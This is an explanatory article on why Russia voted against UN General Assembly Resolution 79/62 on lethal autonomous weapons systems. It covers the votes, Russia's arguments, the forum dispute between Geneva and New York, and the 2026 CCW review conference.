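# Russia's vote against UN General Assembly Resolution 79/62 on autonomous weapons

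## What did Resolution 79/62 do, and how did states vote?

On 2 December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/62, on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. LAWS are weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The members of an arms treaty were already discussing them in Geneva, and the resolution added two days of informal talks in New York in 2025, open to every UN member. Russia objected to the second venue, and states were still disputing where to deal with these weapons when the treaty's members held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026.

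Nine of the UN's 193 members did not vote, according to the roll call in the UN General Assembly's voting record for *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted yes, while China, India and Israel were among those abstaining. Four weeks earlier, on 5 November, the First Committee, which is the Assembly's disarmament committee, had approved the same text by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. Every UN member has a seat on the committee, so the same states could vote on the text twice, but a draft becomes a resolution only when the full Assembly adopts it. The tallies differ mostly because 177 states took part in November and 184 in December.

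Austria and 15 other states, including Brazil, Mexico, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Switzerland, submitted the draft, numbered L.77, on 17 October. Twelve more sponsors joined later, according to the committee's report, the UN General Assembly's *General and complete disarmament* (2024). No sponsor was a permanent member of the Security Council. Austria's representative told the committee that the draft built on a resolution from the previous year and responded to a report by the UN Secretary-General, according to the United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts*.

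### Consensus in Geneva, majority in New York

States have not agreed on a definition of LAWS, and the resolution does not supply one. Common descriptions are close to the one above. For instance, the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes them as weapons that select and attack targets "without human input". This leaves open, among other things, how much a human operator must decide before activation for a weapon to fall outside the category. The resolution's name for the weapons also varies. The word "lethal" appears in the title and a few other places, but most paragraphs use only "autonomous weapons systems".

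The treaty is the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which bans or restricts weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. It has separate protocols for different types of weapons, such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its member states, known as High Contracting Parties, meet in Geneva and set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to discuss LAWS. Despite its name, the group consists of state delegations. In 2023 the parties instructed it to formulate elements of an instrument on LAWS, but left open whether this would be a treaty or something weaker.

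The CCW parties and the GGE decide by consensus, so any member state can block a decision. Some states regard this as a merit. One delegation told the First Committee in 2023 that work should continue in the GGE on the basis of its discussion mandate, its agreed agenda and "the principle of consensus" (UN General Assembly, verbatim record of the 2023 session). Campaigners for a treaty regard it as the main obstacle. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups, wants a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none" (*161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024). The CCW parties held their annual meeting from 13 to 15 November 2024, a week after the committee vote in New York, and it ended without notable progress, according to Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024). The coalition has a stake in that verdict,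 but many governments had also complained to the Secretary-General that years of deliberation in the GGE had achieved little, as Klare (2024) reported for the Arms Control Association in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*.

No state can block a decision alone in the General Assembly. Most questions need a simple majority, and certain important ones need two-thirds of the members present and voting, according to a guide to the UN by CRIN, a children's rights organisation. Abstentions do not count as votes under the Assembly's rules, so Resolution 79/62 received 169 votes. Of these, 166 (98 percent) were in favour, easily enough to pass under either rule. In Geneva, either Russia or Belarus could have stopped it alone, but North Korea could not, since it is not a party to the CCW.

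Resolutions adopted through this easier procedure are not binding on member states. E-International Relations' *Why Have Resolutions of the UN General Assembly* derives this from the wording of the UN Charter, which gives the Assembly the power to start studies and make recommendations. States that voted yes on Resolution 79/62 therefore took on no legal duty, and Russia would not have taken one on by voting yes. Some international lawyers argue that a recommendation can become more than that through later practice, though the orthodox view is that it remains a recommendation. The Assembly does have power over the UN's own affairs. It sets the UN's budget with binding effect, and it can convene meetings and set its own agenda, both of which it does in Resolution 79/62.

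### What the text contains

The UN General Assembly's Resolution 79/62, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), is three pages long. Its sixteen preambular paragraphs (PP) give the Assembly's reasons, and its twelve numbered operative paragraphs (OP) set out what is to happen.

In the first operative paragraph (OP1), the Assembly "notes with appreciation" the Secretary-General's report, which it had requested in Resolution 78/241 of December 2023. The report summarizes submissions from states and others, without prejudice to their individual positions. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 GA1HS Study Guide* (2025), a handbook for student simulations of the UN, reproduces the report's summary, which says that the report covers definitions, concerns and possible benefits, the state of the discussions, next steps, and the Secretary-General's own conclusions. The report draws on 58 submissions from more than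 73 countries and another 33 from the International Committee of the Red Cross and civil society groups, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). In OP2, the Assembly welcomes the high number of submissions and notes a broadly shared view in them that states must address the problem "with utmost urgency", adding that they should do so "in particular" through the GGE.

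The next three paragraphs also concern the Geneva talks. The Assembly encourages all UN members to take part in the GGE, if only as observers, and to consider joining the CCW (OP3). It calls on the GGE to fulfil its mandate as soon as possible, "preferably by the end of 2025", and on the CCW's parties to spare no effort to that end (OP4). It invites the parties to take the Secretary-General's report into account (OP5). In OP6 it adds that the subject needs a comprehensive approach that includes legal, technological, ethical, humanitarian and security perspectives.

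The new element, in OP7 to OP11, was two days of open informal consultations that the Assembly would hold in New York in 2025 on the Secretary-General's report. All member and observer states could take part fully, along with international and regional organisations, the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry. The consultations were to proceed "in full complementarity with" the GGE in Geneva and help it fulfil its mandate, but they could also take up matters that the GGE might not yet have discussed in detail (OP7). The Assembly invited the GGE's chair to brief members (OP8), asked the Secretary-General to facilitate the talks (OP10), and wanted them to follow a GGE meeting if possible, so that one could inform the other (OP11). The talks needed no addition to the UN budget, according to the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the reports of the First Committee*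 (2024), which records "no programme budget implications" for the draft.

Finally, OP12 puts LAWS on the provisional agenda of the next annual session. This guaranteed the sponsors another chance to propose a resolution. The Assembly's members voted on a further resolution in 2025, which Stop Killer Robots (2025) again called a modest approach.

The resolution's verbs reflect what the Assembly controls. The GGE answers to the CCW's parties, so the Assembly can only "call upon" the group or "invite" the parties. The Assembly can act by itself on its own meetings and agenda, so there it "decides" (OP7, OP9 and OP12). The resolution directly brought about only two days of talks and an agenda item.

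The resolution does not ban any weapon or open negotiations on a treaty. The passage closest to a prohibition is PP6, in which the Assembly reaffirms that states must not use any weapon, autonomous or not, that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. This rule already applies to every weapon, and PP6 leaves each state to judge which autonomous weapons it rules out. The passage closest to a call for a treaty is PP13, in which the Assembly notes the Secretary-General's repeated calls for a legally binding instrument with a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the rest. The Assembly does not endorse those calls or repeat them in the operative part.

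Some of the resolution's supporters had wanted more. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian official who was a key figure in work on the text, told Klare that he welcomed the new venue but regretted the two-day limit and wished the focus on international regulation were more explicit. Stop Killer Robots called the resolution a small step forward and blamed a few "highly-militarised states" for demanding changes that narrowed it. The coalition did not name the states, so the claim is hard to check, but it fits the wording of OP7, where nearly every clause ties the New York talks to the Geneva group's mandate.

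### Votes on single paragraphs

A delegation that objects to one part of a draft can ask for a separate vote on it. In this paragraph vote, states vote yes to keep the paragraph, no to delete it, or abstain. They then vote on the draft as a whole. When a large majority supports the draft, the paragraph nearly always survives, so in practice the vote serves to record which states object to which parts.

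Russia and Israel requested the votes on L.77, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024*, a listing by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The listing does not specify which state requested which vote. In the debate summarised in the United Nations' *Prospect of Giving Machines Autonomy to Inflict Harm Raises Serious Moral Concerns*, Singapore's delegate said that until that autumn the First Committee had not disclosed such requests, and that even its chair had not known who made them. On 17 October, the day Austria submitted L.77, the committee agreed to a proposal by Singapore and South Africa that the chair must name the requesting state if any member asks. India's representative warned that disclosure might stifle dissent, especially from less powerful states.

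On 5 November the committee voted separately on nineteen paragraphs of L.77, ten in the preamble and nine in the operative part, and kept them all. Support was highest for OP6, on the comprehensive approach (148 to 0, with 8 abstentions), and lowest for OP9, which sets the place, length and participants of the New York consultations (131 to 4, with 20 abstentions). No paragraph drew more than five votes against. On 2 December the plenary voted on the same nineteen paragraphs and also kept them all. OP9 again had the least support (134 to 3, with 21 abstentions). The United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* reports that the plenary adopted 72 disarmament texts that day in nearly 200 recorded votes.

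The paragraph votes are not directly comparable with the vote on the whole text, because only 154 to 157 states took part in each of them in committee, about twenty fewer than voted on the full draft a little later. OP9 received 131 votes in favour and the full draft 161. Most of that gap consists of delegations that did not vote on the paragraph, so it does not show that 30 of the draft's supporters had misgivings about the consultations.

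Nobody requested a separate vote on OP3, OP4 or OP5, the paragraphs that direct states to the CCW and its expert group. At the same meeting, the committee adopted a general resolution on the CCW without a vote, according to the UN General Assembly's list of proposals. Russia voted against ten of the nineteen contested paragraphs, including all six from OP7 to OP12, and abstained on the other nine. According to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), the delegation considered the aim of the whole document unacceptable.

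## What reasons did Russia give for voting no?

Russia saw the resolution as undermining the Group of Governmental Experts, which discusses lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In its explanation of vote, which the Russian Foreign Ministry published in an unofficial English translation, the delegation called the Convention the "only optimal" platform for these discussions and warned that a parallel track in New York could keep the group from reaching consensus. It also objected that the draft dwells on the weapons' dangers and neglects their benefits, gives human rights and ethics too much weight, and uses two terms for the same weapons. Russia added that existing law is sufficient and that deadlines and bans would prejudge the outcome of the talks.

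The ministry dates the statement 6 November 2024, although the First Committee voted on 5 November. Both dates are probably right, since the committee's report records the vote at the 30th meeting on 5 November and a 31st meeting on 6 November. The delegation also speaks of its vote in the past tense, so it most likely explained the vote a day later. This may be why Reaching Critical Will does not list Russia among the delegations that explained their votes on L.77.

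Russia probably did not speak on the resolution again in the plenary on 2 December. Reaching Critical Will's listing marks the explanations of vote that delegations gave there, including a Russian one on a missile code of conduct, but has none on autonomous weapons. According to a United Nations transcript from the same session, a delegation should, as far as possible, explain its vote only once, unless it votes differently in the plenary. Russia voted no both in committee and in the plenary.

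### Ten votes against and nine abstentions

Russia listed the ten paragraphs it had opposed, and the committee's roll calls match its list.

| Paragraph | Content |
|---|---|
| PP1 | The Assembly's 2023 resolution on LAWS |
| PP9 | A resolution of the UN Human Rights Council |
| PP10 | Conferences on the subject outside the CCW |
| PP13 | The Secretary-General's calls for a legally binding instrument |
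| OP7 | Purpose of the New York consultations and their relation to the GGE |
| OP8 | Invitation to the GGE's chair to brief members |
| OP9 | Place, length and participants of the consultations |
| OP10 | The Secretary-General's help in holding them |
| OP11 | Their timing in relation to the GGE's meetings |
| OP12 | LAWS on the Assembly's agenda for the following year |

Nine of the ten paragraphs concern work on LAWS outside the CCW. The exception, PP13, concerns a treaty. Russia was the only state to vote against PP1, which merely recalls that the Assembly adopted a resolution the year before.

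Russia abstained on the other nine paragraphs, which include much of what it criticised in its statement. The Assembly describes the dangers of autonomous weapons in PP3 and PP4, affirms in PP2 that human rights law applies to them, and asks in OP6 for an approach that includes ethics. Russia disliked this emphasis but did not vote to delete any of these paragraphs, which suggests that it cared more about where states discuss LAWS than about how the Assembly describes them. Some of the abstentions have other explanations. Russia says international law fully applies to these weapons, for instance, so voting against PP2 would have been awkward. Voting against PP4 would not have raised that problem, and India did so.

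Concern for the GGE cannot fully explain Russia's vote. On 6 November, only Russia and North Korea voted in committee against a separate draft about artificial intelligence in the military domain, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. That draft asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, focusing on areas other than LAWS. The GGE does not cover those areas, so the draft could hardly take work away from it. A general reluctance to let the Assembly take up military AI would account for both votes. The United Nations also reported that Russia had cast the only votes a day earlier against drafts on the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, both of which states negotiated outside the CCW.

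### Dangers and benefits

Russia said it consistently opposes language that focuses on the "challenges", "concerns" and "negative consequences" of LAWS. It argued that a balanced discussion must also consider their advantages, because suitable systems can be much more effective than human operators and can make errors and miscalculations less likely.

Russia is right that the resolution emphasizes dangers over benefits. The dangers it lists include an arms race, escalation through miscalculation and the spread of these weapons to non-state groups. But the Assembly also says in PP5 that new technologies could help protect civilians, and the Secretary-General's report covers possible benefits as well. Russia did not mention PP5, and nobody requested a separate vote on it. Russia could fairly have objected that PP5 is about new technologies in general, while the Assembly attributes the dangers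 to autonomous weapons in particular, but that would have been a smaller criticism of the text's balance than the one it made.

Russia has offered little evidence that autonomous weapons make fewer errors. In 2023 it told the First Committee that presentations to the GGE had used concrete examples to show the value of such weapons in defence, counter-terrorism and dealing with mines, but it did not name any of the presentations (UN General Assembly, *First Committee 28th meeting*, verbatim record, 2023). In its 2024 submission to the Secretary-General, Russia called the greater effectiveness of LAWS "common knowledge" and gave reasons but no data. It argued that such systems can reduce harm caused by an operator's mistakes, mental or physical state, and "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes", and that more accurate guidance can lower the risk of unintended strikes on civilians.

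The mention of moral attitudes is odd because, although they may distort an operator's judgement, they may also lead a soldier to hold fire when an attack would be unlawful. A fair comparison with machines would have to count both effects.

In the same submission, Russia argues that existing "highly automated" systems do not belong in a special category that needs immediate restrictions, and it reserves the term LAWS for fully autonomous ones. If so, the record of weapons already in use is weak evidence about LAWS. Intercepting incoming missiles is easier than telling fighters from civilians in a town, so good results at the first task would not show how well a machine would do at the second.

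### Is existing law enough?

Russia's legal argument is that international law, including international humanitarian law, fully applies to lethal autonomous weapons systems and needs no modernisation or adaptation. The Assembly agrees with the first claim, affirming in the resolution's second preambular paragraph that international law applies to autonomous weapons systems. The second claim does not follow from the first, since a rule can apply to a weapon and still be too general to settle how states may use it. The Assembly leaves open whether the law needs adapting.

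A state could share Russia's doubts about new law and still vote yes. The United States told the committee in 2023 that the time was not right to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument, but it supported the resolutions in both 2023 and 2024.

Russia gave a fuller version of the argument in its 2024 submission. It said that existing law already prohibits using LAWS indiscriminately, disproportionately or against civilians, and requires precautions to protect them. It added that the person planning an operation decides whether and how to use the system, and the official who assigns the mission and orders its use is responsible. States also have to review the legality of new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia noted that Article 36 does not prescribe how to carry out a review or oblige a state to publish the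 result. It considers a universal, mandatory procedure unnecessary but would accept a voluntary exchange of good practice.

Article 36 lets each state review its own weapons in private and by its own method, so other states have no way to check whether it is implementing existing rules fully and in good faith. In practice this weakens Russia's case, because Russia wants states to rely on such implementation to resolve concerns about LAWS.

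Russia accepts that humans should control LAWS. It suggests limiting the types of target, how long a system operates and over what area, and ensuring that humans can intervene and switch it off. A treaty could require these measures, but Russia wants each state to choose among them. Russia and advocates of regulation could therefore agree on many limits and still disagree about whether states should be obliged to observe them. Russia also rejects the phrase "meaningful human control", which those advocates often use, saying that it has no general relation to law and politicises the discussion.

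### Human rights and ethics

The delegation complained of an "unwarranted emphasis" on human rights and ethics. It saw no basis for treating the principles of humanity, public conscience and human rights law as "the absolute and only sufficient condition" for restricting a type of weapon.

The references to humanity and public conscience come from the Martens clause, which Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate, proposed at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. The clause is meant to protect people in wartime when no treaty covers their case, and the CCW's preamble contains a version of it. Russia's view that the clause cannot make a weapon unlawful by itself is respectable, though lawyers disagree about it.

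However, the Assembly does not claim otherwise in Resolution 79/62. It names human rights law alongside the UN Charter, international humanitarian law and international criminal law in preambular paragraph 2, and lists ethics as one of five perspectives in operative paragraph 6. The closest it comes to a prohibition is in preambular paragraph 6, which is based only on international humanitarian law. Russia's objection applies better to some campaigners' arguments for a ban than to this text.

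Iran had made a narrower objection in 2023. It said that it supported human rights in principle, but that each subject should stay in its own specialised forum. Iran's objection fits Russia's votes better than Russia's own argument does. Russia voted against PP9, which refers to the Human Rights Council, but only abstained on the paragraphs that mention human rights law and ethics without referring to another body.

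### Terminology

Russia is right that the resolution switches between two names for these weapons, one with the word "lethal" and one without. The difference could matter, because the name without "lethal" might include weapons that destroy equipment or injure people without killing them. Russia warned that using both names could cause legal uncertainty and make it harder for the GGE to agree on a common characterisation. Using both seems unlikely to do much harm, because the resolution is not binding and contains no definition that could compete with one from the GGE.

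Russia's 2024 submission helps explain why it cares about the wording. In it, Russia defines a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) as a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carries out combat and support missions "without any involvement of the operator". Russia also says a definition should not be based only on functions, hold back technological progress, or sort weapons into "good" and "bad" ones. The usual description of LAWS, however, is based on functions, namely selecting and attacking targets.

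Russia's definition is much narrower than the usual one. Read literally, it excludes munitions, possibly including loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target and then crash into it. It also seems to exclude any system that an operator supervises. This is hard to reconcile with Russia's advice, in the same document, that operators should continuously monitor LAWS and be able to stop them in an emergency. If states adopted this definition, new rules on LAWS would apply to few weapons, if any.

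### Deadlines and the outcome of the talks

Russia also said that it opposes "artificial" prohibitions and deadlines, and opposes prejudging the results of the talks even more. OP4 gives the GGE a deadline of the end of 2025, but only as a preference. Russia was not against end dates as such, since it had welcomed the group's mandate until 2026 and hoped that the group would agree on substantive conclusions in time for that year's review conference. Russia also did not ask for a separate vote on OP4, so the deadline was probably a minor grievance.

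Russia's objection that the resolution prejudges the outcome is stronger. The CCW's parties had left open what form an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems would take, and preambular paragraph 13 draws attention to one form, a binding treaty. But the Assembly only notes the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty and does not commit anyone to one.

### What changed after 2023

Russia had already made most of these arguments on 1 November 2023, when it explained its vote on the first LAWS resolution. It said that the draft would undermine the GGE, that autonomous weapons can make fewer errors than people, and that existing law needs no update. Its sentence on humanity and public conscience was nearly the same in both explanations. The complaints about mixed terms and deadlines were new in 2024, although Iran had objected in 2023 that the draft did not clearly define LAWS.

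Russia's language on a treaty became somewhat milder. In 2023 it opposed "any international legally binding instrument" on LAWS, as well as a moratorium on developing and using them. In its 2024 submission it saw no convincing reasons for "immediate" restrictions and called talks aimed at negotiating "rules of behaviour" premature, wording that leaves room for a later change of position.

Russia opposed four paragraphs in 2023 and ten in 2024. Three of the four have direct successors among the ten, covering human rights, outside conferences and the next year's agenda. Most of the increase comes from the five paragraphs on the New York consultations, which were not in the 2023 text.

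### The comparison with outer space

Russia's position on weapons in space is quite different. On 29 October 2024, a week before the vote on LAWS, it told the First Committee that only new legally binding norms can keep weapons out of space, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry. The United States, Japan and Argentina had proposed a resolution reaffirming that states must not place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. Russia objected that this might seem to legitimise placing other weapons there. It proposed two amendments, and the committee rejected both.

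Ray Acheson, who directs Reaching Critical Will and campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, accused Russia of inconsistency. In *From the Ashes of the First Committee*, Acheson (2024) reported that Russia had called it unacceptable to suggest that states would "limit themselves to reaffirming already existing international legal norms". Yet Russia, Acheson wrote, has for years blocked work in the CCW by insisting that existing norms are sufficient for autonomous weapons, cluster munitions, incendiary weapons and mines other than anti-personnel mines. The same editorial also accuses the United States, the United Kingdom and France of complaining about stagnant debates on space while watering down the resolution on LAWS.

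Russia does not appear to have replied. It could say that the two cases differ. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 keeps weapons of mass destruction out of orbit but does not generally ban conventional weapons there, which leaves a specific gap in the law. IHL governs the use of every weapon in armed conflict, including autonomous ones.

This answers the charge of outright contradiction, but it depends on IHL being precise enough for autonomous weapons, which the other side disputes. Russia's worry about the space resolution also applies here. If reaffirming a limited ban can seem to permit whatever the ban leaves out, reaffirming that IHL applies to LAWS can seem to permit any autonomous weapon that its owner considers lawful.

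## Must talks on autonomous weapons stay in Geneva?

No rule confines the talks to Geneva, and the two days of consultations in New York did no visible harm to the Geneva group. Russia still has a serious argument, because most of the states that build LAWS prefer to meet under the CCW, and rules would achieve little if those states ignored them. But Russia has also used the CCW's consensus practice to stop the talks there from becoming negotiations, so its preference for Geneva is hard to separate from its opposition to a treaty.

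Russia called the CCW "the only optimal" platform and said in its explanation of vote that transferring the discussion elsewhere, or launching parallel processes, "seems counterproductive at this stage", according to the Russian Foreign Ministry. Russia was arguing about what works best. It did not claim that the General Assembly lacked the power to hold talks, and "at this stage" leaves room for another forum later. The resolution left the GGE and its mandate in place, so only the objection to parallel talks applies to it.

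Russia repeated the claim in October 2025, after the New York consultations. In *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, Vorontsov (2025) called the GGE the "best suited platform" and said that moving the topic to other forums "is counterproductive", this time without "at this stage". Both texts are unofficial translations, so the missing phrase may mean little. He also mentioned, without objecting, that the UN Disarmament Commission was considering military AI, and asked only that such work not duplicate other efforts. The Commission meets in New York and is open to every UN member, but it works by consensus. One remark is thin evidence, but it suggests that Russia cares more about deciding by consensus than about meeting in Geneva.

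### What the CCW's parties agreed

Russia said that two agreed documents, the eleven Guiding Principles on LAWS and the outcome document of the 2021 review conference, confirm its view. The CCW's parties adopted the Guiding Principles by consensus in 2019. In the last principle, they agreed that the CCW offers "an appropriate framework" for dealing with the subject and seeks to balance military necessity and humanitarian considerations. This principle supports Russia's point about balance, but the phrase "an appropriate framework" allows for other frameworks.

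Under the 2021 decision, which United Nations (2022) quotes, the GGE was to continue its work and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The decision did not make the group the only forum for the subject. The CCW's parties could not have done so anyway, since they cannot decide for the General Assembly. The CCW had 128 parties in November 2026, so at least 65 of the UN's 193 members were outside it.

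Many states share Russia's preference for Geneva. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) lists 14 delegations that called the CCW "the" or "the most" appropriate forum in November 2024, among them China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Canada called it only "an appropriate forum". France, the United Kingdom and the United States still voted for Resolution 79/62, so a state could prefer Geneva and accept two days of talks in New York.

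### Who takes part, and in what

Russia's strongest point is that the GGE includes the states that develop and use these technologies. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, made a similar point at the New York consultations. He says in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* that the CCW's parties include "all major military powers", unlike those of some other weapons treaties. This is broadly right, though there are gaps, such as Iran, a large producer of military drones.

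However, the same powers still took part when talks were held in New York. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists the United States, China, India, Israel and Russia among the speakers. Australia also spoke for a group of 21 states that included France and the United Kingdom, according to the Australian Mission to the United Nations' *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). Attending a discussion, though, commits a state to far less than joining a treaty does.

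Russia also said that a second venue is unnecessary because states outside the CCW may attend the GGE. In den Bosch confirmed that they may attend, but as observers they have no part in the group's decisions. They could gain a say by joining the CCW, which Russia, in den Bosch and the Assembly all encourage. The New York consultations gave these states an equal hearing, but no decisions were made there.

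The resolution's supporters argued that consultations in New York would add to the Geneva talks. Austria and New Zealand called the consultations complementary and said they would bring momentum and inclusivity, Varella reports, and Ireland wanted to discuss concerns beyond IHL. Russia saw no "added value", arguing that the GGE already covered the "entire possible range of issues, including legal, technical and military aspects". Ethics is missing from that list and from the kinds of expertise that the GGE's 2023 mandate calls for, which are legal, military and technological.

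On this point in den Bosch agreed with the supporters. He said initiatives outside the GGE, including the New York consultations, cover topics that the group discusses only briefly or not at all, because its mandate is narrow and it has few meeting days. As a guest he had reason to be polite, but he also had more reason than most to object if the consultations threatened his group.

### The disputes over observers

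Russia told the First Committee on 6 November 2024 that "all interested parties are welcome" in the GGE. A week later, at the annual meeting of the CCW's parties, it refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the other parties restricted non-governmental participants. According to Varella, Russia wanted each organisation to speak only once, informally, after states had finished all substantive items, and "only in a nonpoliticized manner".

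Russia said that the rules on observers were vague and that observers had politicised earlier meetings. Austria replied that any state can already raise a point of order against an improper statement. Germany questioned whether the meeting had the authority to reinterpret its rules so drastically. The parties lost most of the first day, then continued informally without confirmed rules. Stop Killer Robots reported that the public livestream therefore ended before the substantive discussion, though civil society groups could stay and take part.

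Russia had given Geneva's openness as one reason not to meet in New York, yet within days it was narrowing that openness. This did not strictly contradict its assurance, which concerned the GGE, because its conditions applied to a different meeting and did not target states outside the CCW. Russia was also not alone in limiting access, since in den Bosch held an informal meeting on the GGE's draft text for CCW parties only.

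The following year's annual meeting lasted 31 minutes. Varella (2025) writes in *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* that the meeting's president had accepted the post on the understanding that the parties would cut the meeting from three days to one and make only administrative decisions. She suspects that earlier procedural fights also made it hard to find a president for the 2026 review conference.

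Russia's main target in November 2026 was the European Union, an observer at CCW meetings since 1995. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, reports that two meetings on existing CCW protocols ended on 12 and 13 November without agendas because Russia had made its consent conditional on new limits for observer organisations. These organisations were to speak in a single segment at the end of the day, which would stop if any party complained of politicisation. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty, but he quotes a Russian representative's explanation that the EU had continued to "abuse its status as an observer" to politicise the discussion.

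The EU had often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so the complaint had a real basis. But silencing the EU would have gained Russia little, because all 27 of its members are CCW parties and could make the same criticism. Ireland called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and the United States and the United Kingdom also objected.

On 16 November Russia blocked the review conference's agenda in a dispute over observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). States still debated a treaty that week, partly in closed sessions.

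### Did the New York consultations harm the GGE?

The consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025 and were open to all countries. Officials from 96 countries attended, along with UN agencies, the Red Cross and non-governmental organisations, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Those 96 countries are just under half of the UN's members, and fewer than the number that belong to the CCW.

Acheson (2025), in *It's Time to Write the Rules on AWS Before Algorithms Write Them*, reports that participants in the consultations discussed legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions. She concludes that the consultations achieved their two aims of widening the discussion beyond the GGE's and letting delegations without a place in the GGE learn and take part. Although Russia had voted against the consultations, it took part and spoke on the first day.

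Russia had warned that talks in another venue could undermine the GGE's efforts to bring positions closer together. At the group's next session, in September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations "within the CCW", Russia's preferred forum, on the basis of the chair's draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). In October Vorontsov welcomed the GGE's "substantive work" and expected meaningful results, and he did not mention any damage from the New York talks. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus, including the elements of an instrument that its mandate required, according to a United Nations transcript.

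The GGE missed the preferred end-of-2025 date, and *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) described the report as "significantly watered down". But *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026), written for Reuters on the last day of the session, reported that the obstacle was opposition from those two countries. Russia's prediction therefore has no support so far. It may still prove right about a larger process, since two days of talks are little evidence of what a permanent second forum would do.

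### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what should follow the GGE's report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a new CCW protocol with binding rules, to be completed by 2028. Reuters reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, that about 100 countries favoured binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

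The proposal became weaker as the week went on. The most detailed account is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, who describes these stages:

| Time | Text under discussion |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
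| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

Løvold writes that both the United States and Russia gradually weakened the text, and that Russia was still resisting at the end. Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. This statement is second-hand, but it fits Russia's stated policy. In a working paper for the November 2024 meeting, the Russian Federation (2024) had said that the GGE should work on the basis of a "discussion mandate and the principle of consensus". Reuters also attributed the weaker outcome to Russian opposition.

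The conference ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. Reuters reported that the agreement left open whether future measures would be legally binding. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story carried by KSL, reports that UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had hoped for a binding deal that year. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

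The new mandate is a modest advance on earlier ones. In 2021 the parties told the GGE to elaborate "possible measures", and in 2023 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). Now they want the instrument itself. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reports in *各国同意两年内制定监管致命自主武器协议* (2026) that the conference's president said the work would establish which weapons IHL prohibits and which ones states could regulate. If so, the substance of "prohibitions and restrictions" may return even though the words are gone, but any state can still block the result.

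Diplomats also use "elaborate" for drafting treaties. In 2019 Russia sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime. The Assembly adopted it by 79 votes to 60, although the United States and EU members objected that it would duplicate existing work. So Russia was willing to start a treaty process by majority vote in New York when it wanted the treaty.

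### Consensus and the military powers

Critics of consensus can point to the conference, where about 100 states wanted binding rules but a few opponents kept them out of the mandate. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the CCW has turned "from an aspiration to a requirement". Delay matters because weapons development continues in the meantime. CCW states first held expert meetings on LAWS in 2014, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Brazil told the 2024 meeting that having all the major players present is an advantage of the GGE but should not excuse "indefinite delays".

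The case for consensus is that it keeps the military powers involved. In den Bosch would rather take extra time than accept "a relatively quick fix" with little support among them. The CCW has produced binding rules by consensus, including a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1995, but its most recent protocol dates from 2003.

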